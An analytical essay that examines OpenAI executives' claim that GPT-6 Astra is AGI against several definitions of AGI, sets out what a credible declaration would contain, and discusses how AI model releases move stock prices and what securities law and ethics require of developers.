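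Brockman's most quoted sentence is "For me personally, I do think we're there." Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places it in the briefing, while AGI Society links it to an interview recorded before the launch, Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). Brockman was vaguer elsewhere in that interview. According to 卜's *OpenAI总裁* ("OpenAI's president"), he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

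Huang went further on 6 September in a short post on X, reproduced in Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. He gave the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra and noted that ChatGPT, o1 and Astra had all come within four years. Then he wrote "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI and gave the number of chips coming next. Huang sells chips to OpenAI, but he doesn't work for it and couldn't declare anything on its behalf.

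OpenAI did not formally declare that Astra was AGI. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), called Astra "a major step forward in AI capability", which is a much smaller claim. But many readers will have thought that OpenAI had declared AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, while Android Authority wrote on the same day that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI.

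Both readings are understandable. Brockman said "personally", but he was speaking as OpenAI's president at an event OpenAI held to promote the model, and his closing line omitted the word. An executive in that position can foresee that journalists will attribute such a remark to the company. If OpenAI didn't hold the view, it could have said so in one sentence on the launch page.

### Four definitions and one set of results

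On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, published a comparison of Astra's public results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other abilities that the proposed tests cover.

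OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's best evidence under this definition is computer use. Earlier agents needed a purpose-built connector for each program, and many programs had none, whereas Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen. It can therefore attempt a large share of office work, but this doesn't show that it does the work better than people. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A person might score lower on any of these, so the scores are weak evidence without a human comparison that covers most of the economy.

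The charter also has no exception for physical work. Astra plainly falls short if the work of nurses, builders and cooks counts, but the question is open if only computer work does. Even the word "most" is easily misquoted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave OpenAI's old definition as covering "all" economically valuable work, which is a much stricter standard.

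Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. An AI can therefore meet the charter's threshold and later fall below it without any change in its abilities. Suppose an economy has $60 billion of work that an AI does better than people and $40 billion that it doesn't. The AI qualifies because it outperforms people at 60% of the work by value. Competition from the AI then cuts the price of the first kind of work by three-quarters, reducing its total value to $15 billion. The AI now outperforms people at only $15 billion of the $55 billion total, or 27%, so it no longer qualifies.

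**Levels of AGI**, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, rates a system's breadth and performance separately. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The DeepMind researchers rank general systems from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) up to superhuman. They already counted ChatGPT as emerging AGI at the time.

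On this view, Brockman's declaration came three years late, and people should have asked him which level Astra had reached. Its launch scores aren't enough to tell, because most of them give the share of tasks it completed, while the levels compare a system with a percentile of skilled adults. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, and Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the benchmark's game levels. But a model can be better than most people at unfamiliar puzzle games without being better than most accountants at accounting.

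*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems against that standard from 0% to 100%. It adapts human tests for ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, and each counts for a tenth of the total. The list draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to divide human intelligence into separate abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. According to the paper's summary, both were strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories.

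Astra's launch results come from different tests, so they can't be converted into a score of this kind, but they do raise a question about its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately so that strength in one doesn't hide weakness in another. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between moves. Keeping a record during a game is useful, but it isn't the same as learning something and remembering it days later. The total score can also mislead, since a system with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90%.

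**The Marcus-Brundage tasks** come from a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose ten different tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. The easier ones include following the plot of an unseen film and learning a new video game within hours. ARC-AGI-3 provides partial evidence on the video game task. Another task is translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, which Astra did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

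Three of the ten tasks require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. A system that fails these three can complete at most seven tasks, which is too few to pass. Hardly any human would pass either. The list is a reasonable test of some abilities, but it sets a much higher standard than matching a well-educated adult.

The same results are therefore consistent with general intelligence having existed since 2023 under one definition and not existing yet under another. The answer under the other two definitions depends on measurements that the launch didn't include.

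### What a perfect score can't settle

Brockman posted on the day of the launch that ARC-AGI-3 was now "saturated", meaning that models had reached the top of its scale. ARC Prize has warned against treating saturation of the test as proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubted there would ever be a single test for something general.

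A test like this is better at ruling AGI out than at establishing it. If ordinary people can learn these games and a model can't, the model lacks something that people have. How much a pass proves depends on how many systems without general intelligence would also pass. Suppose someone believed before the launch that Astra had a 20% chance of being AGI, and that any AGI would pass. If half of non-general systems of its kind would also pass, the result should raise the estimate to 33% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)). If only one in twenty would, the estimate should rise to 83%.

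Nvidia's perfect score with Claude Opus 5 suggests that passing isn't that rare. Nvidia gave the model lasting memory and a supervisor program that detected when the model was repeating itself without making progress. But François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected within hours that Nvidia had cleared only the public demonstration games, which isn't the same as scoring 100% on the benchmark.

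On the Artificial Analysis index, however, Astra scored level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind both Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (Willison, 2026). If this index measured general intelligence and Astra's score were high enough to count as AGI, Sol and the two rivals' models would count too. A developer that declares a particular model to be AGI should explain why its previous model wasn't.

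OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem can't serve as the explanation, because an unreleased model found it. The AGI Society warns against adding together what different systems have done. Generality is supposed to belong to one system. A company that owns a chess program, a translation program and a theorem prover has three narrow systems, not one general system. OpenAI could also have run the internal model with far more computing power or human guidance than any customer gets, and outsiders had no way to test it.

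If the internal model is the better candidate for AGI, OpenAI should make the claim about that model. It would then have to say that the model exists, that the public can't use it, and what evidence OpenAI can show. This would probably worry people more than a claim about Astra, which is a good reason to be clear about which model the claim refers to.

### What a declaration can trigger

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It wrote that it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wanted to avoid a final race in which nobody had time for safety.

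The promise applies only while OpenAI is behind, so OpenAI could escape it by declaring AGI first. That gives the company a reason to declare early and to avoid admitting that a rival is close. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra on two broad tests in OpenAI's own launch table, so if Astra is AGI, Anthropic was at least close to it. OpenAI kept competing and released two more models within three weeks. It may have judged that Anthropic didn't meet the conditions, but outsiders can't tell, because the charter leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

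OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to have much more immediate consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the agreement's wording over seven years.

| Date | What depended on AGI | Who or what would settle whether AGI had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft would commercialise OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies | No public test |
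| 2023 | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and possibly an earlier end to its access to confidential research methods | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it |
| February 2026 | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the announced terms | No process announced |

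The 2023 test was easy to apply but had little to do with intelligence. A narrow system could have passed it by placing advertisements extremely well, and even a brilliant system would have failed if OpenAI had given it away.

OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), dated 27 April, doesn't mention the panel and sets fixed dates instead. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded from this that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed it in September, telling reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

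The change removed one source of bias, because under the old terms OpenAI could gain commercially by declaring AGI and Microsoft had an interest in disputing it. But it also removed the only formal outside check that OpenAI had accepted on such a declaration. If Brockman had said the same thing in November 2025, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was declaring AGI, and he would probably have spoken more carefully. By September 2026 he could say it without affecting the contract, though OpenAI still had to consider its investors and a planned stock offering.

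### Whether to use the word at all

Some people would drop the term AGI. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and cognition, told Science Friday that it is badly defined and rests on the false assumption that people have general intelligence. She thinks human intelligence is specific and suits the environments people live in. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025, when Fortune (2025) described a wider turn against it in Silicon Valley. He later admitted, in a podcast quoted by Windows Central, that "we never defined that."

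The case for dropping the term "AGI" is good. A hospital deciding whether to use Astra needs to know what the model does with patient records and how often it makes mistakes. A security team needs to know that Astra can find unknown flaws. Neither learns anything more from hearing the model called AGI.

But OpenAI can't drop the word as easily as Mitchell can. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and its promise to assist a rival depends on how close that rival is to AGI, so the promise is meaningless if the term is. Before dropping the term, OpenAI should replace it in the charter with something measurable and say publicly what it has changed. Altman also uses the word when it suits him. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that, at a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to invent things that matter and called that "a very AGI-like thing".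 Walsh agreed that AGI was a marketing term, but thought OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

Others would want developers to announce AGI early, as a warning. Developers see new abilities months before anyone else, and if they wait until everyone agrees that AGI has arrived, governments and workers will lose the time they need to prepare. A mistaken early warning may also do much less harm than a correct one that comes too late. Developers' obvious interest in making their products sound powerful isn't enough reason to dismiss the warning. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, considers the frontier companies lousy messengers on safety but thinks ignoring them would be foolish.

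This argument strongly supports early warnings but gives little reason to use the word AGI in them. When OpenAI warned in August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for hacking, companies could respond by installing overdue updates. It's hard to say what anyone should do on hearing that AGI has arrived. Altman's remark to Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" sounded like a warning without using the term, while "Welcome to the AGI era" didn't sound like one.

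People may also tire of repeated AGI announcements and ignore the one that matters. In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote of "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls. The same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI was already here. Altman told *Forbes* that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

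A third possibility is to let outsiders decide whether general intelligence has arrived. Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He had a point, because a company shouldn't be the only judge of a claim that raises its own value, and Huang had even less access to the evidence than OpenAI did.

But outsiders disagree with each other. Agüera y Arcas still thinks AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of moving the goalposts. It notes that Marcus helped develop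 the scored definition of AGI but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is partly fair, because although Marcus can defend both standards, he should say which one applies before he sees a model's results.

Brockman's suggestion that users should decide is the weakest version of this position. Users can judge whether Astra filled in their tax return correctly, but not whether it outperforms people at most work, and they can't see the models OpenAI hasn't released. Outsiders can give a useful verdict only if the developer gives them access and everyone has agreed on the question beforehand.

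For these reasons, a developer should normally describe specific abilities and avoid the term "AGI", even when it has something alarming to report. If it still wants to say that AGI has arrived, or has made a promise that depends on AGI's arrival, the claim has to meet a much higher standard than Brockman's did.

### What a responsible declaration would contain

OpenAI already had a good precedent in September 2026. Two days before Brockman's briefing, it confirmed Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. The rating had a written definition, OpenAI had tested the model against it and published the results, and the rating required the company to tighten security and restrict access. Brockman, OpenAI's president, then made a far broader claim about the same model without a written definition, published test results or any required action.

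A declaration should begin with a definition that the developer published before testing the model. The definition should specify whether physical work counts and whether the model is compared with an average adult or a skilled one. OpenAI could keep its charter's definition, but it would have to list the jobs included and fix their weights as of a given date, so that falling prices don't change the result.

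The **test** needs a pass mark, also set in advance, and people should take it under comparable conditions. No single test is likely to be enough. A developer using the charter's definition might sample several hundred tasks from across the economy and have both experienced workers and the model do each one. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which were the model's. To claim that the model is better at most such tasks, the developer would need the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's win rate to be above 50%. With 400 independent tasks of equal weight, the model would have to win about 55% of them (0.55 − 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/400) ≈ 0.501).

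The **evidence** should meet the same standard as any other capability claim, and results from a stronger internal model belong in a separate statement.

The developer should also report dissent, starting with its own staff's. In the same week, Altman and Brockman disagreed about whether the question mattered, and people had to piece this together from a podcast and a press briefing. Reporting internal disagreement would make the company's declaration more credible, because readers could see that not everyone with access to the evidence drew the same conclusion.

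Reviving the panel from the Microsoft agreement, with better rules, could provide an outside check on such declarations. The developer shouldn't choose all the panel's members, and they should have access to the model, report any money they receive from the industry and publish their reasons. They should also be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Government safety testing can't take the panel's place. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US review Brockman cited is voluntary and, by its own terms, carries no power to approve a model in advance. When Forlini asked about the process, Brockman declined to explain it.

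On the evidence available on 3 September, OpenAI could have made a less striking but accurate announcement, such as this: "Astra beats the median player at most levels of a set of unfamiliar games and can operate much ordinary office software. We haven't shown that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Our president believes we have reached AGI, our chief executive doesn't find the term useful, and the company takes no position."

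Finally, a company that believes it has built a system better than people at most work should state the **consequences for its own conduct**. It might protect the weights more heavily, delay the next large training run until outsiders have examined the current model, or carry out the charter's promise by offering to cooperate with rivals. If the company would change nothing, the public can reasonably treat the declaration as advertising. The company should commit to any changes before it knows whether the model will pass, because afterwards it will have a strong incentive to decide they are unnecessary.

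## How announcements move markets, and what developers owe investors

A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect it to make, so one AI developer's announcement can change the value of companies it has never dealt with. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to much of the industry. If investors decide after an announcement that AI will need fewer chips, they pay less for Nvidia's shares that day, before any customer cancels an order.

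Announcements move markets by changing what investors expect about demand, costs or competition. News that a developer has trained a strong model cheaply suggests lower chip sales, which hurts Nvidia, but also lower costs for running AI services, which helps companies that use a lot of AI. News of another strong model suggests that its rivals will have to cut their prices. A single release can have several of these implications, and investors also have to guess how much of the news share prices already reflect.

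### Abnormal returns

Shares move every day for reasons unrelated to AI. To estimate the effect of one event, economists work out how a share usually moves with the whole market, then subtract the movement they would have expected that day. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's actual return and *R*ₘ is the market's. *β* measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and *α* is the share's usual return when the market is flat, which is close to zero over a day or two.

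Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the market reactions to two Chinese models in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). He reports that Nvidia fell 17.0% around R1's release, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5%. If we assume that Nvidia's *β* is 2 and its *α* is zero, its expected loss from the market's fall is 3.0%, and its abnormal return is −17.0% + 3.0%, or −14.0%. Around Kimi K3's release, Nvidia fell 4.6% and the index again fell 1.5%, so the same calculation gives an abnormal return of only −1.6%.

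Subtracting the return predicted from the index removes some of the effect that the economist wants to measure, because the index includes Nvidia. Nvidia made up between 6% and 7% of the S&P 500 in January 2025, so its fall accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of the index's 1.5% drop.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga's own figures are raw returns, with nothing subtracted.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
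|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | n/a | −35.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost value. Taboga interprets R1's release as news about the cost of making AI. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. Investors concluded that the industry might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

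K3 offered no such saving. Moonshot charged $3 and $15, and K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests with it cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga thinks investors saw one more supplier at the existing price. That was worst for Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba and Tencent also publish good open models, but they have other income from shops, cloud services and advertising.

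Neither comparison shows that a release caused the falls. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July, investors were also marking down chip shares after a long rise, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Other news could have pushed prices up as well as down, so Taboga warns that the releases' effect could have been larger than the falls. He also uses windows of different lengths, measured from the close on the first day to the close on the last, with one trading session for R1 and two for K3.

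Press reports were less careful. *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026), from CNN, blamed K3 for stock market falls of more than 6% in South Korea and Taiwan and 4% in Japan. But it also describes overnight US attacks in Iran and oil above $85 a barrel, and all three economies import nearly all their oil. Shares in the chipmaker Micron had already dropped sharply from their peak in late June.

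The differences between companies are better evidence of K3's effect than the size of the overall fall. Oil prices can't easily explain why Zhipu lost 35.1% while Alibaba lost 0.7% and Xiaomi gained 3.9%. K3 is the most likely reason, unless other bad news about Zhipu arrived in the same two days.

Investors may still have overreacted. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one after R1 (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). Within days, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it did not have enough computers to serve everyone, so for a while K3 could take fewer customers from its rivals than one would expect from its test scores.

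### DeepSeek's training cost

DeepSeek published the figure that alarmed investors, $5.576 million, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about a month before the crash. It is the estimated cost of training V3, the base model from which the company made R1. The main training run took 2.664 million hours of chip time, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final stage took 5,000. The report multiplies the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

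DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. Since it is a notional rent for one training run, it also leaves out salaries, the cost of building a computing cluster, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Taboga cites a later peer-reviewed account that gives about $294,000 as the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good answers.

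DeepSeek's reported chip time is plausible, although some analysts doubted the company's numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million chip hours. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. That is about eleven times as many hours as DeepSeek reported.

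The gap looks much wider in dollars. Taboga quotes a Stanford estimate of $170 million for the same Llama model, about thirty times DeepSeek's figure, compared with eleven times in chip hours. Most of that difference comes from the assumed price of an hour of chip time, which works out at about $5.50 in the Stanford estimate and $2 in DeepSeek's, so an investor who compared the dollar figures was partly comparing rental prices.

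DeepSeek's statement was accurate and disclosed its main omission, but readers mistook the cost of one run for the cost of building a competitor to OpenAI. DeepSeek had time to correct them. It released R1 on 20 January, and public attention peaked a week later, when its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store and Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). A developer that sees people misreading its figure on this scale should publicly repeat the caveat, which would take one sentence, even though it would lose some flattering publicity.

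Investors then inferred that cheaper training would mean lower chip sales. DeepSeek isn't responsible for that inference, which has been wrong so far. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

### What happens after an ordinary release

R1 and K3 are famous because prices moved so much after their release, so they're a poor guide to the usual effect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers 29 releases from five frontier companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from other developers, between March 2024 and early 2026.

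The researchers first measured how closely each US share had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Their data on AI use came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. They then compared the top fifth of shares on this measure with the bottom fifth. The table gives the average gap in returns between the two groups. The adjusted figures subtract the returns expected from the market, company size and other standard factors.

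| Trading days around the release | Frontier companies, raw | Frontier companies, adjusted | Others, raw | Others, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.13% | 0.61% | 0.46% | 0.28% |
| Release day to next day | 0.70% | 0.45% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Release day to five days later | 1.73% | 0.93% | 0.98% | 0.25% |

The typical release thus helps the shares most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, rather than causing a crash. The evidence is fairly weak after adjustment, since only one of the six adjusted figures, the 0.93%, is statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level.

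The choice of window matters too. Borri and colleagues date R1 to 20 January 2025, a US market holiday, so both shorter windows end before the 27th, when Nvidia's stock fell.

For frontier companies, the gap between the two groups begins before the release. Leaks, official previews, or a habit of launching models when technology shares are already rising could explain this, but the study can't distinguish between them. It also sorts releases by company, so a small Google model counts as frontier while Moonshot's Kimi K2 doesn't. The averages therefore can't show whether near-frontier models move prices less than frontier models do.

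### Anthropic's announcements of February 2026

Some companies' shares fell sharply three times in February 2026 after Anthropic posted about its products, though none of the posts introduced a new model. On 30 January, Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, its office assistant, including one that reviewed contracts and sorted non-disclosure agreements. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents, fell about 20%. In its instructions for the plugin, Anthropic told users to have a licensed lawyer check the output.

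On 20 February, Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which searches software for flaws and suggests repairs. CrowdStrike's shares fell about 8% that day and Okta's about 9%. Anthropic had called the tool a limited research preview and required a person to approve every repair. CrowdStrike mainly watches computers for intruders and Okta manages log-ins, so neither company depends on selling a code scanner.

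IBM's shares fell about 13% on 23 February, their worst day since 2000. Anthropic had posted that Claude Code could do much of the analysis that makes it expensive to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still use on IBM mainframes. Translating a program doesn't by itself move it off the mainframe, and IBM had offered its own AI tool for COBOL since 2023. Investors that day were also reacting to new US tariffs and to a widely shared Citrini Research essay about a hypothetical economic crisis caused by AI in 2028.

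The posts announced little compared with the size of the losses that followed. But investors may have been pricing in what Anthropic would do next, and they had some reason to. Less than seven weeks after the security post, the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

### Whether a developer answers for the losses

Anthropic owes IBM's shareholders no compensation for a loss caused by true news about competition. Anyone who owns part of a business takes the risk that a rival will offer something better. If Anthropic had kept quiet to protect IBM's share price, people who bought IBM shares in the meantime would have paid too much.

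Anthropic still seems to bear some responsibility for how it delivers such news. By the third fall in share prices, it could foresee that a product post might cut another company's value by a tenth. It could have stated each tool's limits in the first lines of the post and published after US markets closed, as listed companies often do with their own results. Investors would then have had an evening to read the post before the next main trading session. These steps are easy for a developer to take and don't require it to hide or delay anything important.

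A developer is to blame for the losses its false news causes. If it lies about what its tool can do, a rival's shares might fall from $100 to $87 and recover when the truth comes out. A pension fund that sold at $87 because it believed the developer has lost $13 a share to the buyer.

When a developer makes a vague claim, investors have to guess what it means, and prices follow their guesses. How much the developer is to blame depends on whether it knew which guess people were likely to make and could have corrected it in a sentence. A selective leak is wrong even if it is accurate, because the person who hears first can trade with someone who hasn't heard.

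US law gives shareholders little recourse when another company's lies cost them money. In a 2004 case, shareholders of JDS Uniphase, which made optical parts, sued its customer Nortel for misleading statements about Nortel's business. A federal appeals court ruled against them because they had bought shares in JDS, not Nortel. IBM's shareholders would probably face the same obstacle if an AI developer lied about COBOL, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, could still bring its own case. A developer therefore has a wider moral duty to other companies' investors than those investors can enforce in court.

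### Misleading a developer's own investors

The main US rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. The rule applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones. A speaker breaks it only if they knew the statement was misleading or were reckless about whether it was. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

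Regulators have already used securities law against exaggerated claims about AI, often called "AI washing". In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC acted against Presto Automation, a listed company that had claimed its drive-through system removed the need for human order takers, although people had to step in for most orders. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the privately held shopping app company Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers abroad were making by hand.

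In each case, the regulators alleged that the company described an automated system it didn't have. A frontier developer's system usually works, and the dispute is over how well. OpenAI came closest to a half-truth when it published Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. An investor who sued would still have to show that the comparison mattered to the value of OpenAI's shares and that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly. That would be difficult because anyone could read the like-for-like figures on ARC Prize's site.

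The law doesn't require a developer to tell investors everything it knows. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence doesn't count as a misleading statement under Rule 10b-5. Listed companies have further duties to report, and Regulation FD bars them from giving material information to analysts or selected shareholders without also giving it to the public. Regulation FD doesn't apply to OpenAI, which is a private company.

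Trusted access makes this harder to manage, because it depends on telling some people first. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview for weeks before the public knew what it could do. Their staff could have guessed that the announcement would move security companies' shares, and some may have known about serious unpatched flaws in listed companies' products. Anthropic couldn't safely publish those flaws, but it could require each partner to list everyone who has this information and bar them from trading shares in affected companies until it is public. Developers should include such terms in every early-access agreement.

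### OpenAI's AGI remarks and its planned share offering

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document that precedes a public sale of shares. It hadn't decided when to sell them, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company said it announced the submission because it expected the news to leak. That was a good reason, because an announcement, unlike a leak, reaches everyone at once.

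US publicity rules are meant to stop a company preparing its first public offering from stirring up demand before investors have a prospectus to check its claims against. The company can still give customers ordinary factual information. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company went public. Google dealt with the problem by adding the interview to its prospectus, which made the company legally answerable for what the founders had said.

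On 3 September, about three months after OpenAI's submission, Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived. On 11 September, Sam Altman ruled out an offering in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given public concern about safety (Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026)). By the end of the month, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026)). On 4 November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready to go public in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, adds that OpenAI wanted to finish the private round before Anthropic listed its shares, which Anthropic hoped to do by the end of 2026.

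Postponing the public offering doesn't remove the duty to be accurate, because private investors can overpay too. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion before the round, $30 billion buys about 2.1% of the enlarged company. Now imagine that a mistaken belief about AGI had inflated that valuation, and that the company was really worth 10% less. The new investors' stake would be worth about $27 billion, and they would have handed almost $3 billion to the existing shareholders. (The 10% is invented. There is no good evidence that Brockman's remarks changed the price at all.)

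Brockman gave an opinion, and opinions can mislead investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the US Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion if the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it, or if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. Brockman probably believed what he said. But he didn't define AGI, and an investor might assume that the president of OpenAI had compared Astra with some definition.

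The remarks were probably still lawful. Brockman called AGI fuzzy and presented the view as his own, and Altman had publicly dismissed the term two days earlier. Courts often treat claims this vague as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. The vagueness protects OpenAI, but it also means the remarks gave investors almost nothing they could use to value the company.

Any OpenAI prospectus should either state that the company makes no claim to have built AGI or support the claim with a definition and evidence. OpenAI would have good reason to choose its words carefully, since the protection US law gives to many companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

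Taboga notes that in the days after K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly pursuing a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. A developer about to sell shares gains directly from a dramatic launch, so it should have someone outside the marketing and fundraising teams check each claim before publication.

### Trading by staff

An Anthropic employee who had read the COBOL post a day early could have made a lot of money by betting against IBM. A recent case suggests that insider-trading law can cover shares in companies other than one's employer. Matthew Panuwat worked for the drug company Medivation and learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. He bought options on Incyte, a similar company, whose shares rose when the deal became public. In 2024, a jury found him liable. Medivation's policy barred staff from using its confidential information to trade in other companies' securities,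 which helped the SEC's case.

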